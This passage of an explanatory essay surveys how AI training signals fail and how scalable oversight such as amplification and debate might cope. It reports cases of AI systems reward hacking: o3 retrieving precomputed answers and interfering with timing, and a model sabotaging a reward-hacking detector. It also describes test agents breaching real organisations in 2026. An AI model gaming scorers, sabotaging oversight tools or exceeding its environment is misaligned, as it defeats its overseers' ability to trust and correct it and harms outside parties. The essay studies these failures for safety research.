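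Answer B also includes advice to take a double dose after missing one, which is dangerous with this medicine. The judge has applied every criterion correctly, but the worse answer wins because the rubric has no criterion for bad advice.

The developer therefore adds a penalty of 5 points for anything dangerous. If the judge always notices the problem, B's score falls to 5. If it misses the problem one time in ten, B scores an average of

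0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5

which is still well below A's 9. A judge doesn't have to be perfect for training to push in the right direction. But the model being trained may discover a phrase, perhaps "as most pharmacists recommend", that makes the judge miss the problem nine times in ten. B's average is then 9.5, and training will favour both the bad advice and the phrase that hides it. A developer who had tested the judge on ordinary answers would have measured an error rate of 10% and seen no cause for alarm. This is why Schaul requires feedback to go on agreeing with the observer as the agent changes.

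### How often judges disagree

He et al. measured how often judge models agree when applying written rules. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's principles for Claude, such as "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters judged whether the responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about equal treatment and one about wanting only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85%.

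These figures sound worse than they are, because a single dissenter among five is enough to break unanimity. If each judge independently departs from the right verdict with probability e, the chance of some disagreement is

1 − (1 − e)⁵ − e⁵

This reaches one half when e is only about 0.13. For the two worst rules, e would have to be about 0.32, which would be a serious problem for a training signal. Real judges don't err independently, though, and five judges with the same blind spot would agree on a wrong verdict.

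He and colleagues also use a finer measure, the entropy of the verdicts:

D = − Σ P(y) ln P(y)

where P(y) is the share of judges who gave verdict y. It is 0 if all five agree, 0.50 if they split four to one, and 0.67 if they split three to two. The researchers took the five rules with the highest average entropy and told the judges how to interpret them, using 12 approaches borrowed from law. Some told the judge to keep to the words, and others told it to consider the purpose. Without any such guidance, entropy was at or near its highest for all five rules. Guidance helped with some rules much more than others.

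By default, all five models tended towards the broad reading, as Fuller might have done, but the strength of this tendency varied between models and between rules. Most of the models read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly, but a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity very broadly. A developer who replaces one judge model with another may therefore change what the training rewards without changing the rules.

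Another remedy is to rewrite the rule. He et al. had one model read a rule in 12 different ways while a second program revised the wording to reduce disagreement among the readings, and they report that this made verdicts significantly more consistent. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong. If the rule were "The response must contain the word 'careful'", judges would always agree on whether a response met it, but it would be a bad measure of caution.

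Mechanical checking also leaves some questions to judgement. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes using formally verified law as a reward for legal AI. A program could check that an argument covers every factor the law requires, in the right order and with valid steps between them, but not whether a driver's behaviour was "reasonable".

### Models that find the scorer

Programming tasks scored by automatic tests can also reward behaviour that their designers didn't intend. Earning a high score this way is called reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's model o3 did this in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program faster. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned that,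 and interfered with the timing.

This is the same failure as the upturned Lego brick, except that this system could read the instruction. When METR described such behaviour to o3 and asked ten times whether it fitted what the user wanted, o3 answered no every time. The result supports both Barnett's claim about understanding and the people at MIRI who said that understanding was never the main difficulty. It counts against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's hope that an agent which knows what the sentence means will have no reason to do anything else, because training on scores can give it one.

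### Putting principles into training

Developers have tried to get round this by training models on the written principles themselves. He and colleagues describe the two stages of Anthropic's original method, Constitutional AI (2022). People first wrote a list of principles, the constitution. A model trained to be helpful answered potentially harmful requests, a copy of it criticised each answer using one randomly chosen principle, and the model revised the answer. After several rounds, the developers trained a new model on the revisions. In the second stage, that model produced pairs of answers, a judge model chose the one that better followed a random principle, and reinforcement learning used these choices as its reward.

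OpenAI's version, *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024), teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. A judge model that can see the rules scores the result. In both methods, the model learns from the text of the principles and a judge uses them as its standard, so all the problems with judges remain.

The principles can also be vague or conflict with one another. He and colleagues criticise phrases such as "most acceptable" for giving no usable guidance, and note that other principles conflict, such as being as helpful as possible and being safe. In one project, about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles. Their proposals included that AI should accept people of all races and religions, and that nobody should train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Courts deal with such conflicts through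 tools such as appeals, precedents and an order of priority among laws, but He and colleagues found few equivalents in Constitutional AI.

More recent documents partly address these criticisms. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gives them, so that a user can't override the company's rules. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 has a short list of absolute prohibitions, but mostly it explains the reasons for its guidance and asks the model to use judgement. This approach is closer to Fuller's than to Hart's. It should help in unforeseen cases, provided the model has learned the reasons and not just how to cite them. It also makes violations harder to identify, because a judge has to decide whether the model weighed the reasons well.

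*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes using existing law as a minimum standard. It acknowledges that legal rules are ambiguous, like all instructions in natural language, and lists as an open question whether a system could game the measurement of its compliance.

### The same reward and a different lesson

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) tested what a model learns when a score rewards the wrong thing. In this experiment at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the program exit early with a signal that the tests had passed. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they allowed such cheating.

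The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with imaginary criminals. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further training with human feedback on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks.

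The researchers then changed the wording of the training prompt. One version told the model to cheat whenever it could, saying this would help the researchers understand their environments. The model cheated almost all the time, and the tests rewarded it just as before, but it misbehaved 75 to 90% less on other tasks.

This probably happened because the model had learned from human writing that cheating goes together with other bad behaviour. Cheating suggests an untrustworthy character if it goes against the designers' wishes, but an obedient one if it was requested. The rewarded actions fit both characters, just as the pupil's answers fit both ways of counting, and a sentence in the prompt helped determine which character the model learned.

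The researchers had planted the knowledge of how to cheat and had picked tasks with weak tests, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way. It does show that the reward alone doesn't determine what a system learns. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect, but nobody could have predicted that effect from the meaning of the words, since the prompt that produced the better-behaved model was literally an instruction to cheat.

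### Environments larger than their descriptions

In 2026, several tests went wrong because the description of the environment was false. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, describes a July security test in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test involved about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main motive was apparently to find out how the test's scorer worked. Anthropic disclosed the same summer that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

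These were evaluations, but the same mistake can occur in training. An environment includes everything a system can reach, whether or not its designers know about it. Designers are unlikely to prohibit or penalize something they believe can't happen.

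## Whether people can supervise AI by judging what it says

The fourth premise of the argument from language to safety is that people can judge a system's results in language, catch mistakes that the reward missed, and so correct a system whose goals nobody wrote down exactly. This is plausible for answers that a person can check. But someone who can't tell whether a long proof or a 10,000-line program is correct can only go by how convincing it looks, so training on their judgments rewards the system for looking convincing.

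Amplification and debate are methods of scalable oversight, which means letting people supervise work they couldn't check unaided. Both break a hard question into pieces small enough for a person to judge.

### A tree of people

Suppose a head teacher wants to know whether replacing the school's gas boiler with a heat pump would save money over ten years. She isn't an engineer, but she can see that the answer depends on smaller questions, and she gives each one to an assistant:

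- How much heat does the school need in a year? (200,000 kilowatt-hours)
- What does that heat cost with the boiler? (£15,000 a year)
- What would it cost with the heat pump? (£12,000 a year)
- What would the heat pump cost to buy and install? (£20,000)

Over ten years the school would save £30,000 on running costs and spend £20,000 on the pump, a net saving of £10,000. The assistants can divide their questions in the same way. The one with the third question might ask what electricity costs (24p per kilowatt-hour) and how much heat the pump delivers for each unit of electricity (four units). Its answer is then 200,000 ÷ 4 × £0.24 = £12,000.

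Amplification trains a model to replace the assistants. In imitative amplification, a model M learns to imitate a person answering questions with M's help, a procedure Hubinger writes as Amp(M). At first M is little help, so it learns only what a person can answer almost alone. In the next round the person can leave those questions to M and work on harder ones, which M then learns too. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) reported that amplification could learn complex behaviour efficiently without an external reward function, though only in algorithmic environments.

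The ideal limit of this process is called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is a tree in which a person answers a question by consulting other people, each of whom can consult more people in the same way. If each person consults four others and the tree extends ten levels below the first person, the bottom level alone has about a million people (4¹⁰). Nobody would run the whole tree, because the trained model stands in for each branch. Hubinger notes that a model would match HCH exactly only with infinite data, model size and training time.

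How capable the tree can be depends on whether people can always divide a task they can't do into easier ones. If some problems need an insight that no collection of smaller answers can replace, a system trained this way will perform worse than one that has such insights. But developers could train the people in the tree to divide questions well.

### Is imitation safer?

Hubinger's safety argument for imitation relies on its known optimum, HCH. In January 2020, he contrasted imitative amplification with approval-based amplification, which rewards a model when a person assisted by copies of it approves of its answer. The ideal limit of the approval-based method is a tree in which people alternate with models trying to win their approval, and that approval can be gamed. He had a similar worry about debate, because nobody knows what perfect play before a human judge would look like, and some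 false claims may be easier to defend than true ones.

No real training run reaches its optimum, but Hubinger thought knowing the optimum still mattered. As training becomes more powerful, systems find ways to score well that the designers didn't intend. If even a system with a perfect score would be safe, there are fewer ways for this to happen.

Commenters objected, among other things, that two models can give identical answers while one of them also breaks into the computer it runs on. Hubinger replied that he would define a model's output to include every channel through which it can act. The security tests of 2026 suggest that designers don't always know what those channels are.

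Another objection was that human society is also made of people, yet it does things no sensible individual would choose. A misleading argument might corrupt one person in the tree and spread to the others through that person's answers. Careful instructions could reduce this risk, but they might also limit what the tree can do. One commenter pointed out that people told to answer only simple arithmetic questions would form a perfectly safe HCH, so calling HCH safe means little without saying how capable it is. Hubinger called this a good point and said he thought HCH was more likely to be uncompetitive than unsafe.

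The most serious objection is that people can't solve some problems just by dividing them up. The head teacher's question reduces to a few sums, but "design a better heat pump" may require searching through thousands of designs for the one that looks best. The tree then contains a search for the design that wins approval, which is what imitation was supposed to avoid. Christiano doubted that imitation would be competitive, and had already moved to approval-based amplification by the time Hubinger wrote.

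### Two debaters and a judge

Irving, who worked with Christiano on amplification, liked the idea but thought some questions would need very deep trees. In *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he describes debate as a modification that allows much shallower trees by having an opponent choose which branch to examine.

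In a debate about the heat pump, Alice claims that the school will save £10,000. Bob disputes only one number. He says the pump delivers four units of heat per unit of electricity when it warms water to 35°C, but only three when it warms water to the 55°C that the school's old radiators need. The yearly cost would then be £16,000, which is more than the gas costs. Alice answers that the school fitted larger radiators last year, and these work at 35°C. The judge only has to find out whether the school fitted them. She can ignore the other branches of Alice's argument because Bob, who wants to win, has found nothing wrong with them.

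Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, used the theory of computation to estimate how far this could extend a judge's reach. They treated the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If someone offers the judge an answer with supporting evidence to check, the class grows to NP, which includes puzzles that are easy to check even if they are hard to solve. With one statement from each side, the honest side can win if

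there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

where q is the question, x is the first debater's statement, y is the reply, and H = 1 means that the judge accepts x. If the number of turns can grow polynomially too, optimal play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE. This class contains all the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

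For example, a judge this weak can help settle how many prime numbers there are below 10²⁰. Suppose Alice states a total, then splits the range into halves and gives a count for each. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this with the half he picked. After 67 rounds, a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

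This only works if Bob knows which half is wrong, which may require counting primes across an enormous range. Bob can do this in the theorem because it assumes optimal play and puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. The theorem also assumes a judge who always applies a fixed procedure correctly, unaffected by fatigue or charm. It doesn't show that training would lead real models to play optimally.

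### A flaw that neither side can find

At OpenAI, Irving hired the researcher Beth Barnes to test debate with people in all the roles. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in August 2026, he describes how her debaters argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found several ways for dishonest debaters to win and changed the rules to stop them. But she couldn't stop one strategy, in which a debater built a long, complicated argument for a false answer and neither side could locate the mistake. The honest debater could only say that there must be a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who really knew of a flaw could point to it.

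Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical example. Alice multiplies two huge primes and claims that the result, x, is itself prime. She and her opponent, Bob, can use a fast test to see that she is wrong, but no known method can find the factors quickly. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor of x. Bob knows that one of them does, but he can't tell which, so he has to guess which range to challenge. Alice can keep dividing whichever range he picks and will probably win.

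An earlier protocol avoids the problem by making the first debater write out the whole argument in advance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version in which one debater gives a probability for each step of a computation, and a cross-examiner may stop at any step and dispute it. The judge settles only the disputed step. But the written argument may be extremely long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for a computer program, the developer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

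Their own method, prover-estimator debate, instead changes Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this on the chosen sub-claim until they reach a question that a person can judge. At that last step, Alice's reward is

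a(z − p)

where p is Bob's estimate and z is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 otherwise. The value of a is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right".

Suppose Alice offers ten ranges, exactly one contains a factor, and neither debater can do better than guess which. Bob can say that x is certainly not prime and that each range is 90% likely to contain no factor. If Alice picks a range at random and says "too low", her average reward is

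0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0

Alice gains nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself. But if all ten sub-claims were true and Bob dishonestly gave each a probability of 0.5, an honest Alice could pick any of them, say "too low" and earn 0.5.

The drawback is that Bob can also reject some sound arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a condition called stability. If each sub-claim's answer has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the answer to the main claim must change with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 90 studies support it, and 60 do. At least 15 of those 60, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If 50 of 99 studies support the drug, only one of those 50 would have to be wrong to reverse the result, so ρ is 50.

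An honest debater needs a stable argument to be sure of winning, but the protection against dishonest debaters doesn't depend on stability. The method therefore errs towards rejecting true claims. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and the bound on Bob's computation grows more than eightfold with each extra sub-claim in a step. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the researchers found the error and corrected it in a version dated July 2026.

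Those three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since proposed a simpler protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, let Bob win immediately by showing that Alice's argument depends too heavily on individual sub-claims. Otherwise, he picks one of her sub-claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. With the 60 studies, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim if Alice is lying about the majority. Over d rounds his chance of following the lie all the way down is at least

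1 / ρᵈ

With ρ at 4 and three rounds, one debate has a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the lie, so about 190 debates would give a 95% chance. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, checking everything would mean judging 99³, or about 970,000, final claims. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other one does. Alice's argument from ranges would fail under these rules if ρ had to be 4, because a single factor in any of the ten ranges makes it wrong. She would need a different argument to defend a number that really is prime.

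Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box that returns answers. Further progress will therefore need some assumption about how people judge. Neither protocol solves the general problem, because the only workable arguments for some true claims may be unstable.

### Debates with real judges

The first experiments tested whether debate helps a judge who sees only part of the evidence. In the original 2018 experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Choosing the pixels through a debate made the program much more accurate than choosing them at random.

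In later studies, the debaters had read a story and the judge hadn't, so the judge had to choose between two answers using the debaters' arguments and quotations. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used human debaters and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used language models as debaters and compared judges who saw a debate with judges who had no help.

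| Experiment | Judge | Baseline accuracy (%) | Accuracy with debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2018 | Image classifier | 59.4 | 88.9 |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | 74 | 84 |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Weaker language model | 48 | 76 |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | People | 60 | 88 |

The last two rows are less impressive than they look, because a judge who knows nothing about a story can only guess, and almost any information would help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Debate did better than consultancy when the adviser's side was assigned at random. Debate also did better than having the judge answer directly when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't, but on other tasks this comparison gave mixed results. These other tasks are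 closer to the situation that matters for safety, in which the judge may have all the information but be unable to use it.

Irving generally liked the 2024 reading experiment but found a further problem with it. A program marked which quotations really came from the story, and honest debaters still tended to win when the researchers turned it off. If the debaters had been playing as well as possible, honesty should have lost its advantage, since nothing exposed invented quotations. Irving suggests that the models were bad at plausible lies or were somewhat inclined to tell the truth. Either way, the experiment didn't show that debate can restrain a skilled liar.

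More recent work covers harder questions and practical training. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, a topic on which many already held strong views. Debate made them about 10% more accurate than advice from a single AI system did, though people who began sceptical of mainstream views gained less. Li and colleagues report that large-scale training in mathematical reasoning has also used something like debate, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. This shows that adversarial checking is useful, though proofs are unusually easy to check.

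In the original proposal, a debate would run for dozens of turns, like an argument between two experts. Irving told 80,000 Hours in August that models' accuracy still decays after a couple of turns. He doesn't expect this weakness in a superintelligent system, so he thinks current experiments reveal little about how debate would work with one.

### When the debaters are more persuasive than people

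Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This is a problem for any method in which a person judges a single AI adviser. If the adviser can change the judge's mind whether or not it is right, the judge's approval is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

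Debate adds an equally skilled opponent, which may or may not cancel the advantage. Suppose that the evidence alone would lead a judge to favour the true answer by odds of 4 to 1, and that each debater's skill multiplies the odds in its own favour:

odds of a correct verdict = 4 × (skill of the honest side ÷ skill of the dishonest side)

If both debaters become ten times as persuasive, the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the judge is right 80% of the time. But if a false claim offers better rhetorical material, making the dishonest side four times as persuasive as the honest side on this question, the judge is right only half the time. An obfuscated argument has a similar effect because it removes the evidence that favoured the truth.

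Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, which suggests that an opponent can do more than cancel a persuasive debater's advantage. This is encouraging, but the models in that same experiment may have been poor liars. The donation result doesn't settle the matter either, because those people heard only one side and weren't trying to answer a factual question.

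Irving compares this to politics. Robert Moses, a powerful New York official, wrote bills containing clauses that gave him more power, and legislators noticed them only after voting. Irving thinks a rival with the same skills could have defeated this tactic by pointing out the clauses. The comparison supports debate when an expert can find the trick. It offers less support when arguments are obfuscated, because the rival suspects a trick but can't show where it is.

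The form of the debate can also protect the judge from being swayed by eloquence. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' software example, two models argue over a large change to a program until they disagree only about which version of a library is installed, which the judge can look up. Many arguments about policy or ethics don't end in a fact that the judge can check. The proofs described above don't cover this problem, because they assume the human judge answers the final question correctly.

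Irving told Filan in 2022 that the original debate proposal was mistaken to keep the judge silent until the end. He said judges need to ask questions and say what they think so far, in case they have misunderstood. Filan worried that a debater could use this information to manipulate them. Irving replied that he wouldn't feel safe with a malicious debater whose only limitation was a poor understanding of the judge, and that the rules have to make honesty the winning strategy.

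### What debate needs besides itself

Even a debate that reliably favours the truth is only part of an argument that a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, set out the rest in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system won't cause serious harm in a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It rests on four claims:

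1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest after the company starts using it.
4. The company can tolerate some errors in the work the agent does.

The first claim needs evidence that the agent explored its options during training and didn't deliberately hold back. The second needs judges who are good enough for the final questions and rules that deal with obfuscated arguments. To support the third, the company would keep training the agent while using it.

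The fourth claim limits where debate can be used. If an agent gives 1,000 answers a day and 99% are honest, ten a day are dishonest. This may be acceptable if the company repeats important experiments, but not if one false answer can do irreversible damage. A guarantee that holds only on average, like the one for prover-estimator debate, can't rule out such an answer.

Irving no longer presents debate as a solution on its own. By August 2026 he had left the UK's AI Security Institute and was chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation working on the alignment of superintelligent systems. He told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments and that the problem affects every method of scalable oversight, including amplification and Constitutional AI. His best guess was that three things would work in some combination: scalable oversight, a theory of how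 models learn, and an understanding of the "personas", or clusters of related traits, that models acquire from human text. He told The Cognitive Revolution that high confidence would also require a "white-box" component, a way to examine what happens inside the network. This would help because a model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of how it reached its answer.

He distrusts evidence from systems that people can still supervise. A Go program trained only against a weak opponent learns bad habits that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. A model trained to satisfy a weaker judge may similarly learn to give answers whose faults the judge misses. Developers can try again if this mistake leaves them with a weak product, but they may not be able to if it gives a superintelligent system the wrong goals.

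Irving also thinks that safe methods may be slower. He suggests that developers might adopt methods two to ten times slower during a temporary pause, but would find it hard to do so while racing one another. On this view, even if language were an excellent training environment, language-based oversight could work but be too slow to be competitive.

### Training in language or answering in language

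Debate and amplification require a system that can discuss its work in words, even if it learned to do that work from something else. Under Christiano's joint training, the agent might learn from images, sensors or a game, while the question-answerer describes in words what the agent has learned. Oversight could then work even if the language-sufficiency claim were false.

Irving believed something close to that claim. He told 80,000 Hours that in 2018 he promised Dario Amodei a document called "Language is enough to get to AGI", and wrote it in early 2019. This makes it more likely that Hubinger was crediting him with the claim itself. Irving reasoned that internet text contains many ways of thinking, good and bad, and that reinforcement learning could select and strengthen the good ones, so he was relying on more than the imitation that Christiano doubted.

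Learning in language still has a practical advantage. A system trained on text already has human concepts and has seen millions of explanations and arguments. One that learned to control a factory from sensor readings might rely on patterns that people have no words for. Joint training could teach it to answer "Will this machine fail today?" but might not teach it to give reasons that a judge could follow.

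Two problems remain whatever the system learned from, and Irving distinguished them in his conversation with Filan. The first is getting a system to report what it knows, which Christiano calls eliciting latent knowledge. The second is making the report short enough to check. Even if a system fully explained a conclusion it drew from 100 terabytes of data, no one could read the whole explanation. Debate addresses the second problem by narrowing the explanation to the part that matters most.

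Joint training could make the first problem worse. Suppose a warehouse system learns to answer "Is this parcel damaged?", and people score its answers by looking at photographs. The photograph shows the parcel's actual condition in 900 of 1,000 cases. In the other 100, the system's other sensors detect damage inside the parcel, but the photograph looks fine. A system that reports the actual condition gets 900 answers marked correct, while one that predicts what people will conclude from the photograph gets all 1,000. Training therefore favours the second system, although both can answer in good English. An opposing debater could help by pointing to a sensor reading that a person can check. If no such reading exists, developers would have to examine the inside of the network to tell the two systems apart.
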